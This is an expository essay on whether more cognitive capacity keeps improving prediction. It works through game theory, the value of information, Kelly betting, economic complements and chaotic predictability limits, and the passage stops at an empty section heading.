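# Does more intelligence keep paying off? Returns to cognitive capacity in predicting the physical world and other minds

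## The question and the concepts it needs

Returns to cognitive capacity are the practical benefits a reasoner gains from thinking more or thinking better. Economists ask how much one more worker or field would add to a harvest, and the same question applies to more computation, more memory, better models and deeper reasoning. People disagree about whether each addition helps as much as the one before, and about whether the answer is the same for predicting the physical world as for predicting other minds.

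A forecaster wants to predict whether it will rain tomorrow, and a rock-paper-scissors player wants to predict whether her opponent will show rock next. Both have past data, can model the process that produces it, and could use a bigger computer. The forecast won't affect whether it rains, but the opponent may be trying to work out what the player expects, and if he guesses correctly he will do something else.

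In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this contrast the starting point of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, faces only "dead" data, such as the weather. He cannot control the weather, but it follows fixed statistical laws, so he can pick the plan with the best average result. Once a second person arrives, each of them tries to maximise a result that the other partly controls. Statistical assumptions cannot capture the variables the other person controls (the book calls them "alien"), because that person also sets them by reasoning, partly about Crusoe. A second person therefore changes the kind of problem Crusoe faces, while extra variables of his own would only make his calculation longer.

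*Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a passage in which Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the same contrast as one between two devils. The Manichaean devil plays poker against the scientist and will bluff, while the Augustinian devil plays a difficult game but is stupid by comparison.

Predicting people can be like predicting things when the people don't react to what the predictor does. Economists often assume that each participant in a very large market faces fixed conditions, as Crusoe does alone on his island. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this assumption plausible but unproved. Someone who privately forecasts an election is in a similar position, because no voter will change sides over a forecast they never see, though some might if it were published.

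### What cognitive capacity includes

Cognitive capacity is what a reasoner can do with given data. It includes computation, memory, the quality of the reasoner's models and the depth of its reasoning, but not the data, the instruments that gather them, or the power to act on a conclusion. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* traces the limits on long-range prediction to uncertain data, uncertain models and limited computing time. More capacity directly eases the limits from models and computing time, but it improves the data only indirectly, for instance by helping the reasoner choose what to measure next. Even with a perfect model and unlimited computers, a weather service would have far fewer observations than it needs to specify the full state of the atmosphere.

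A lack of power to act can also limit what intelligence achieves. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little when it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed asking which other inputs become the bottleneck once intelligence is plentiful. Any measurement of returns to intelligence needs to account for such bottlenecks. If a doctor's diagnoses improve but patients do no better because no drug exists, the lack of benefit reflects the missing drug rather than a limit of intelligence. A clean test would vary only cognitive capacity while holding data and the power to act fixed, but few real-life comparisons do that.

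Every actual reasoner has limited time, memory and computation, and decision making under these limits is called bounded rationality. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Two years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he had asked for a theory of rational behaviour that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". He tried one such theory on two middle-game chess positions. Looking sixteen moves ahead, eight for each side, gives about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. Simon instead searched for a clearly won position and then checked the replies that might spoil the route to it, which left fewer than 100 lines to examine. This method does not guarantee the best move. Capacity is still hard to measure on a single scale, because a better method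 can replace an enormous amount of computation.

Thinking also uses resources. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of rational choice requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to make the theory account for the resources used in thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not show this.

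In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) allowed that the theory of perfect reasoners might be modified to work for stable economies where uncertainty and "outguessing" are not central. Where they are, he thought game theory had greatly clarified the concepts but, in most cases, had not produced advice that people or computers of limited power could use.

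### Units and doublings

The marginal return to an input is the extra benefit from one more unit of it. Returns diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before, so whether they diminish can depend on what counts as a unit. As a made-up example, suppose a forecasting service records its score on a 100-point test as it adds computers.

| Computers | Score | Gain from the latest doubling | Gain per computer added |
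|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | – |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 70 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 80 | 10 | 1.25 |

The score here is 40 + 10 log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) for *n* computers. Each doubling of *n* adds ten points but takes twice as many new machines as the previous doubling, so the gain per added machine halves each time. Returns therefore diminish by the definition above. But if the price of a computer halves every two years, the same budget buys twice as many machines after two years, and the score rises by ten points.

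The scale for the output can mislead in the same way. Suppose a predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. Each step halves the errors, but the second adds half as many percentage points as the first. If the job requires ten correct predictions in a row, each independent of the others, the chance of success rises from about 0.1% to 5.6% to 26%, and the second step is much larger. The same measurements can therefore show steady, falling or rising returns, depending on the scale. This is part of how the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers people who expect steep computing requirements to keep AI weak. It argues that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward.

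### Rock-paper-scissors

The remaining terms come from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates them. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss.

Suppose Ben has noticed that Anna plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If he plays paper, he beats her rock and loses to her scissors, for an average score of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 a round. Rock would average 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and scissors 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Paper is his best response, the action with the highest average score against a given prediction of what the other player will do.

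Anna can reason too. If she expects Ben to play paper, she plays scissors. If Ben expects scissors, he plays rock, and if Anna expects rock, she plays paper. The depth of reasoning is the number of nested steps of the form "I think that you think". A player at depth 0 treats the other player as a pattern, and a player at depth *k* models someone of lower depth. Depth 0 leads to paper, depth 1 to scissors, depth 2 to rock and depth 3 to paper again. Going deeper does not automatically help. If Anna plays rock out of habit and Ben reasons at depth 2, he also plays rock and draws a round that he would have won at depth 0. He needs to reason one step ahead of Anna, so he needs to know how deeply she is reasoning.

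Anna can avoid the chain by using a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be her probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Ben's average payoff is then *s* − *p* from rock, *r* − *s* from paper and *p* − *r* from scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and Ben can profit by choosing that action. All three are zero only when *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3. Playing each action with equal probability is therefore the only strategy that leaves no average profit for an opponent who knows her probabilities exactly.

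When both players mix evenly, they are in the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The value of the game is the average payoff each player can guarantee, which here is zero. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than that value a perfectly informed opponent could win against it, so Anna's habit of showing rock half the time has an exploitability of 1/4.

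A child and a supercomputer both average zero points a round against an opponent who chooses at random with equal odds. A player who spots Anna's habit can average a quarter of a point a round, but thinking further about her fixed frequencies won't raise that. The opponent's play limits how much a player can gain from prediction, and the opponent can change that limit by playing differently.

### Who asks, and why

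Much of the recent interest comes from arguments about AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treated the returns on reinvested thinking as an open problem with large consequences for policy. The question came back in 2026, when the economist Noah Smith observed on his blog Noahpinion that AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, yet daily life and employment looked much as before. Smith cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other limits outside cognitive capacity.

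Others think the limit may lie in intelligence itself. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, conjectured that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower taller. Chollet treats processing speed and unlimited memory as separate advantages of machines. Cognitive capacity includes both, so adding capacity could still improve prediction even if intelligence has the bound he proposes.

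*AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no reasoner can remove, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained human forecasters on geopolitical events such as elections. Sotala had accepted that prediction has real limits but saw no reason to suppose that humans are particularly close to them. Only measurement can settle how close they are, and the answer may differ between fields.

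### Three theses

Three theses give different answers to the comparison between physical and social prediction.

According to the rivalry thesis, returns to cognitive capacity fall in physical prediction because nature is a fixed target, but persist in social prediction because rivals improve. A forecaster who has removed most of the avoidable error has little left to gain, and the weather does not become harder to predict in response. In a contest, the payoff depends on the margin over the other side, so each player has a new reason to improve whenever a rival does. However, the thesis relies on an ambiguity, because a return to one player while the other stands still is different from a return to both. If Anna and Ben both double their capacity, each may have needed to do it, yet neither may be any better off.

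The recursion thesis reverses the order, holding that social returns stop after a few steps of "I think that you think" while returns to physical understanding continue. Rock-paper-scissors makes the first claim plausible, since the chain of reasoning soon runs in a circle and an opponent who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, cannot be exploited. The second is plausible because discovering a law of nature does not change it, so knowledge can accumulate and serve new purposes. The thesis would be weaker if real opponents stay far from equilibrium, as they may, because a good predictor could keep exploiting them. Chaos in some physical systems would also weaken it, and Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that even unbounded intelligence has limits.

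The task thesis holds that returns depend on the task and the measure, and that the divide between physical and social tasks does not decide them. A list by the researcher James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces, sorts professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters and astronomers do well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stock brokers do badly. Chess masters do not fit a physical or social split, because they do well even though their opponents reason about them throughout the game. Shanteau explains the differences by feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. His list compares experts and does not measure what extra capacity would add, so it can only suggest that the physical or social divide does not determine returns. The task thesis would be in doubt if physical and social tasks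 with similar noise and feedback, scored on the same scale, still showed different returns.

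## When a better prediction makes a better decision

The three theses are all about practical benefit, and a prediction helps only when it changes what somebody does. The easiest case to work out is a single decision with no opponent.

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected payoff of someone who sees a signal before choosing, minus that person's expected payoff without the signal. A signal is any observation that bears on the uncertain outcome, such as a forecast. Strictly, this is a theory about data, which doesn't count as part of cognitive capacity, but a reasoner who works out a more accurate forecast from the same data gains as much as one who buys that forecast. In a decision without opponents, a free signal never lowers the expected payoff, because the person can ignore it. In a game it can, because opponents may react to what a player knows.

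### Frost in an orchard

Suppose frost comes on half of all nights and destroys fruit worth 100 unless the orchard's owner lights heaters. The heaters cost 50 a night and prevent the whole loss. Without a forecast, she expects to lose 50 a night whether she lights them or not.

Suppose she now has a forecast that is right with probability *a* on both frosty and mild nights. She lights the heaters when the forecast is for frost, which is half the time, so heating costs her an average of 25 a night. When the forecast is for a mild night, frost comes anyway with probability 1 − *a*, which adds an average of 50(1 − *a*) over all nights. Her average total cost is therefore 25 + 50(1 − *a*) a night. The table also gives the figures for cheaper heaters, which cost 20 a night.

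| Accuracy | Cost a night, heating at 50 | Value of forecast | Cost a night, heating at 20 | Value of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 35 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 99% | 25.5 | 24.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 99.9% | 25.05 | 24.95 | 10.05 | 9.95 |

When heating costs 50, even a perfect forecast leaves a cost of 25, because the owner still has to heat on frosty nights. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% saves 20, raising it to 99% saves another 4.5, and raising it to 99.9% saves another 0.45. Each percentage point saves half a unit, so the savings shrink because each step adds fewer points.

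If heating costs 20 a night and she has no forecast, her best choice is to heat every night. When a forecast with 70% accuracy predicts a mild night, there is still a 30% chance of frost and an expected loss of 30, so she heats anyway and the forecast is worth nothing to her. The expected loss on a "mild" night drops below 20 only when accuracy passes 80%. Improving accuracy from 50% to 80% therefore saves her nothing, while improving it from 80% to 90% saves her 5 a night on average.

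### Why the first improvements can be worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Under their conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, so if information is ever useful, its returns must increase over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and examine its assumptions. The probabilities of the signals must change smoothly as information increases from zero. The best decision must also change smoothly, starting from a single choice that the decision maker would make whatever the signal.

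The orchard owner has only two options, but the theorem also covers decisions that vary by degrees. Suppose a power company must choose how much electricity to generate when demand is equally likely to be one unit above or below average, and its loss is the square of the gap between output and demand. Without a forecast, it generates the average amount and loses 1. If a forecast is right with probability (1 + *θ*)/2, the company's best choice is to shift output from the average by *θ* in the forecast direction, which lowers its expected loss to 1 − *θ*². A forecast with 55% accuracy (*θ* = 0.1) therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.01, and one with 60% accuracy (*θ* = 0.2) reduces it by 0.04. Doubling the forecast's edge over chance quadruples the reduction because a weak forecast justifies only a small change of plan, and small changes near the best plan hardly affect the expected loss.

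The theorem fails when two actions are equally good before the forecast arrives, as with heating at 50. The owner is indifferent, so even a forecast with 51% accuracy can change her decision, and it saves 0.5 a night. Exact ties are rare, though. Chade and Schlee call the theorem's conditions strong but find increasing returns difficult to rule out in any fairly general model. With increasing returns, people will buy a lot of information or none, and they will tend to specialise in producing it. A little extra capacity may then bring no benefit, even where a lot would.

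### What happens when good information piles up

Suppose heating again costs 20 a night and the owner can consult several forecasters, who are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. One forecaster saves her nothing. With two, she can leave the heaters off when both predict a mild night, because the chance of frost is then only 15.5%. This saves her 1.3 a night on average. A third forecaster adds about 1.05 to that saving, and a sixth adds about 0.6. However many she consults, she can't save more than an average of 10 a night.

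Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, showed that the gap between the value of *n* independent signals and the value of perfect information eventually shrinks in proportion to *ρ*<sup>*n*</sup>/√*n*. The number *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more informative signals. The marginal value of the *n*th signal falls at the same exponential rate. For a yes-or-no forecast with accuracy *a*, *ρ* is 2√(*a*(1 − *a*)), or about 0.92 for the forecasters above. Once the owner has consulted many of them, each new one closes roughly 8% of the remaining gap, so the gap halves about every eight forecasters.

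This also limits how much information anyone wants. When forecasts are already cheap and their price falls to a tenth, the owner buys about 26 more if the forecasters are 70% accurate, or about 10 more if they are 80% accurate. The next tenfold price cut adds about the same number. Late in the sequence, another forecast is therefore worth less when the forecasters are more accurate, because the earlier forecasts have already removed most of the uncertainty.

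A weather service that runs one model on a hundred computers gets a hundred forecasts, but they aren't independent. They share the model's faults and the gaps in the data, so they are often wrong together. For the same reason, the benefit of more computation on fixed data will usually run out sooner than Moscarini and Smith's formula implies.

### Accuracy near 100%

An argument from online discussions of superintelligence extends this pattern to intelligence in general. In this argument, each tenfold cut in errors is an equal step, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy is as big an improvement as going from 99% to 99.9%. Suppose an insurer can charge a customer $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1,000,000. If the insurer is 90% sure that the customer won't claim, it expects to break even. Being 99% sure raises its expected profit by $90,000, going to 99.9% adds another $9,000, and going to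 99.99% adds $900. If every step takes as much extra capacity as the one before, the returns to capacity fall exponentially.

The example has a flaw, because an insurer can't become more certain that *every* customer is safe. If one customer in ten claims, the insurer's confidence that a customer won't claim should average 90%, however well it predicts. Better prediction helps by separating the risky customers from the rest. This benefit also reaches a limit once the insurer turns away everyone who would have claimed, and competition from rivals who predict equally well may eliminate the profit before then. So the conclusion holds for this kind of bet, as it does for frost.

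This argument is much weaker as a claim about capacity in general, because a reasoner who is right 99.9% of the time on one question can spend extra capacity on others, including some it answers little better than chance. In the orchard example, when heating costs 50, raising one forecast's accuracy from 50% to 90% is worth 44 times as much as raising another's from 99% to 99.9%. The returns to capacity depend on how many valuable questions the reasoner still answers at close to chance, and on whether thinking harder can improve those answers.

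The second reply concerns chains of steps, such as the ten correct predictions in a row. If each step of a plan succeeds independently with probability *p* and one failure ruins the plan, the longest plan with an even chance of success has ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Reliability per step | Steps with an even chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

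Each tenfold cut in errors makes the feasible plan about ten times longer. Each successive cut therefore benefits the planner about ten times as much as the one before, whereas it benefited the insurer only a tenth as much. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies this reasoning to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. For the feasible length to keep doubling from one step to 16, the reliability of each step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Someone who tracked only single-step accuracy would see progress slowing while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially.

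The calculation assumes that reliability stays constant and that nobody corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that actual models' accuracy per step was not constant on long tasks, and it notes that models may also correct their own errors. A worker who is 90% reliable but notices every failure and can try again will finish 693 steps in about 770 attempts, so becoming 99.9% reliable would save only about a tenth of the work. High reliability is therefore worth most where errors go unnoticed or can't be undone. Longer plans also have to be worth more than short ones, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

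### Betting and reinvestment

Accuracy also counts for more when a predictor can reinvest its winnings. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, he bets everything and doubles his money every time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average fortune, but he will almost certainly go broke eventually.

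Kelly looked instead for the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. Let *q* be the probability that the wire is right, *p* the probability that it is wrong, and *f* the fraction of his capital that the gambler bets each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, so its growth rate in doublings per bet is

*G* = *q* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*) + *p* log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*).

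This is highest at *f* = *q* − *p*, where

*G* = 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q*.

Engineers already knew the second formula as the rate, in bits, at which a noisy wire transmits information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even chances. For bets with more than two outcomes at fair odds, the growth rate is *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits before the signal arrives and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The signal can't remove more uncertainty than there was, so growth can't exceed *H*(*X*), which is one doubling per bet in an even-odds game.

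| Accuracy of the wire | Best stake | Doublings per bet | Average profit on a fixed $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.03 | $0.20 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | $0.80 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.92 | $0.98 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.99 | $0.998 |

The last column is for a gambler whose wife, in Kelly's example, lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The final improvement earns him less than two cents more per bet. A gambler who reinvests gains about 0.07 doublings per bet from the same improvement, which over 100 bets typically leaves him with more than 120 times as much money as he would have had without it. Improvements in prediction can therefore make a very large difference to wealth even when each one adds less to the growth rate than the last.

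Few real bettors could get that far, since they would need someone to keep accepting larger and larger bets at the same odds. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only part of what Kelly's formula recommends, to allow for errors in his estimates, and limited his bets because they moved the market against him.

Kelly's gambler gets new data from his wire. *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, by Barron and Cover, extends Kelly's result to stock markets and also covers a case closer to cognitive capacity, in which two investors have the same data but one has a better model. A wrong model reduces an investor's growth rate by at most the relative entropy between the true and believed probabilities, which measures in bits how far apart they are. In Kelly's even-odds game, the reduction exactly equals the relative entropy. A gambler whose tips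 are right 60% of the time, but who thinks they are right 70% of the time, stakes 40% of his capital instead of 20% and slowly loses money. With a correct model, he would make a profit from the same tips.

Barron and Cover also proved that each bit of information can at most double an investor's wealth, though it may add nothing. They describe a choice between a stock that always returns the money invested and another that is equally likely to lose a quarter or a half of it. Learning which loss is coming provides exactly one bit, but that bit is worth nothing to the investor because the first stock is better either way.

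So a reasoner gains by working on the right uncertainty, and this can even remove the initial range that Radner and Stiglitz found, in which a little information has no value. With heating at 20, a frost forecast that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits and has no value to the orchard owner. A signal that guarantees no frost on one night in 35 and is silent on the rest also carries about 0.029 bits, but it saves her the cost of heating on those nights, or 0.57 a night averaged over all nights. Whitmeyer (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. If the decision maker gets the most useful signal available for each quantity of information, the first small amount has positive value and marginal returns never increase. If she gets the least useful signal each time, the first small amount almost always has no value. Capacity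 that helps a reasoner decide what to find out may therefore start improving decisions earlier than capacity that makes forecasts more accurate in general.

### How much model a prediction needs

Some predictions require a complicated model and are still barely better than a guess. Predictive efficiency measures this by dividing the information a predictor can extract about the outcome by the information it must store to do so, both in bits. All past observations that lead to the same forecast can be grouped together, so the predictor only has to store which group its observations belong to.

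For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, then makes a second coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads in those tosses. To predict the second coin as well as possible, a reasoner needs the number of heads but not their order, and storing that number takes about 4.4 bits on average. Since the number is usually close to 50, the second coin is usually close to fair. Even the best predictor is right about a toss only about 54% of the time and gains about 0.007 bits of information about the toss. The predictive efficiency is 0.007/4.4, or less than 0.2%.

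A cruder predictor could store only whether heads or tails came up more often. This takes one bit of memory and yields about 0.0046 bits, nearly two thirds of the possible gain. The other 3.4 bits of memory add the rest. Returns to a better model diminish steeply here, and they stop once the predictor has the exact count.

An inefficient prediction can still be useful. A gambler with this edge of 0.007 bits who could keep betting at even odds would double his money about every 140 bets. The ratio is an average, so it doesn't show how much one more bit of model would improve the prediction. It also counts memory but not the work of finding the pattern, which may be the harder part. The ratio is most useful as a warning that a field can require a great deal of expertise and still be only slightly predictable.

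### When something else runs out

Economists call two inputs complements when each is worth more if there is more of the other, as with an air force's pilots and planes. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use complements to argue that returns to intelligence level off across a whole economy. They combine a physical input *P* (bodies, machines and materials at work) and an intelligence input *I* into output *Y*:

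*Y* = [*τP*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *τ*)*I*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *τ* is the weight of the physical input. The exponent *ρ*, which is unrelated to Moscarini and Smith's *ρ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements in Kording and Marinescu's sense if *ρ* is negative and substitutes if it lies between 0 and 1. In their baseline, *τ* is 0.2 and *ρ* is about −2/3. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and then increases intelligence. The middle column uses *ρ* = 1/4, an alternative they try. The last column uses the baseline values, but the physical input grows as the square root of intelligence.

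| Intelligence | Output: complements, physical input fixed | Output: substitutes, physical input fixed | Output: complements, physical input grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 | 213 |
| Limit | 11.2 | none | none |

When *ρ* is negative, the intelligence term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, leaving only the physical term. Output therefore approaches *τ*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>*P*, which is 11.2 when *P* is 1. After a thousandfold increase in intelligence, any further increase would raise output by less than 7%. Output has no such limit when the two inputs are substitutes.

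The figure of 11.2 is only illustrative. Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of *ρ*, so they used the rate at which American manufacturers substitute between machines and workers, and they chose an example value for *τ*. As evidence of saturation, they point out that computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s, and that research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year. Both facts fit their model, but they would also fit a world where physical inputs are plentiful and the remaining problems are harder, so they can't show that complements are the cause.

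Output has a fixed ceiling only if the physical input, *P*, is fixed. Kording and Marinescu's formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. If intelligence can design machines that build more machines, the ceiling rises along with *P*. In the last column of the table, *P* grows more slowly than intelligence but without limit, and output eventually grows at the same rate as *P*. Saturation then limits how fast output grows rather than how large it can get, and the pace depends on how quickly intelligence can expand the bottleneck.

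In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses at five things that might limit the returns to intelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose among them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Fourth, laws and people's habits rule out many actions. Fifth, physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

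Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen. Intelligence could help to build the bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. His main example of high returns is the discovery of new tools in biology, which he thinks could go at least ten times faster with many more talented researchers. He argues that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters, and that many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is decent evidence that a lack of ideas held those discoveries back, though any discovery can look overdue in hindsight.

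Others expect the physical limits to ease sooner. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, argued that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. If so, the physical input would grow quickly and returns would level off much later. But robots would not ease the limit that chaos sets on prediction. Amodei thinks even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on each other by gravity, only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today.

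## How far ahead chaotic physical systems can be predicted

A system is chaotic when small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The weather behaves this way, and so can three bodies pulling on each other by gravity. Forecasters never know the starting state exactly, so their initial error grows until it ruins the forecast. The predictability horizon is the lead time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages, such as the usual weather for the time of year.

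### The horizon formula

Let *δ* be the error in the estimate of the starting state and *λ* the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is *δe*<sup>*λt*</sup>. If *Δ* is the largest error that someone using the forecast can tolerate, the forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when *δe*<sup>*λT*</sup> = *Δ*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

If *Δ* is the typical difference between two randomly chosen weather states, *T* is the predictability horizon. A user who needs more accuracy has a smaller *Δ* and therefore a shorter *T*.

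The growth rate *λ* is a property of the system, so a better computer can't change it. Forecasters can reduce *δ*, but the useful range depends on its logarithm, so each tenfold cut adds the same amount, ln(10)/*λ*. Orrell (2002) notes in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* that errors in one standard weather measure, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (about half its value at sea level), can double in 1.5 days or less. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, *λ* is about 0.46 per day and a tenfold cut in the starting error adds 5 days. If the starting error is a hundredth of the tolerable error, the forecast is useful for 10 days. Extending that to 15 days requires a starting error ten times smaller, and extending it to 40 days requires one a million times smaller.

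Cognitive capacity can supply some of that precision. Weather services estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent forecast, and a better method gets a better estimate from the same observations. Once the method has extracted all it can, only more or better instruments will reduce *δ* further. Heninger and Johnson observe that weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly over time, and guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

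The formula implies that the planets can be predicted much further ahead. Astronomers estimate that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, roughly every five million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take more than 100 million years to reach 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Over a thousand years it would grow by only 0.02%, so chaos makes no practical difference to a table of eclipses. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. In the passage that Heninger and Johnson quote, he gave astronomy as a feeble example of such an intelligence, but errors in the planets' positions grow hundreds of millions of times more slowly than errors in the weather.

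Cutting the error tenfold therefore extends forecasts by about 12 million years for the planets and 5 days for the weather. The extra 5 days are far more useful, because existing forecasts of the planets already reach further ahead than almost anyone needs. This supports the task thesis, since two physical systems that obey known laws give such different returns.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

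According to the formula, forecasters can reach any lead time if they make the starting error small enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a simple chaotic system with this property in 1963. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is much harder to predict, because errors grow faster on smaller scales. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, errors in its individual clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. The small errors then spread to larger scales. Even if forecasters observed every large storm perfectly, their forecasts of those storms would eventually fail because of clouds and eddies they hadn't observed.

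Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a worked example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that a model with perfect observations can predict storms 7 days ahead, and that its only fault is ignoring everything smaller than a box. Halving the width of the boxes removes the largest of the neglected errors. If errors on the next scale down grow twice as fast, the new model gains only 3.5 days. Another halving gains 1.75 days, and the total after endless halvings is

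7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

Each halving of the boxes' width requires four times as many boxes to cover the Earth and about twice as many time steps, so it takes at least eight times as much computing to gain half as many days as the previous halving did.

The sum is finite only if the gains shrink fast enough, which depends on how much energy the flow has at each scale. If the energy falls off as *k*<sup>−*p*</sup>, where *k* is the number of waves per kilometre, an eddy of width *L* turns over in a time proportional to *L*<sup>(3−*p*)/2</sup>, and errors on that scale take about as long to grow. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence *p* is 5/3, so each halving of *L* multiplies the time by 0.63, and the gains add up to 2.7 times the first one. When *p* is 3 or more, the times don't shrink, so there is no fixed limit. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for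 Predictability Estimates* (2024) describes how the meteorologist Douglas Lilly built a series of this kind from turnover times.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) call this fixed limit *the real butterfly effect*, which is also their paper's title, to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of chaotic systems. The name comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today responding to Palmer, argues that it couldn't, because friction between air molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. This objection barely weakens the argument for a limit, which only requires errors in clouds to spread.

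A stronger reason for doubt is that nobody has proved the two-week limit from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Palmer connected the question to whether those equations always have smooth solutions, which was then an unsolved problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has since solved it with an AI-generated proof that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where smooth motion breaks down, in finite time. But a proof that some flows break down doesn't establish a two-week limit for ordinary weather. Lorenz (1975) had already pointed out that, in theory, predictability must decay, but the theory doesn't give the rate. Estimates of the rate have to come from models and data.

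### Experiments with smaller starting errors

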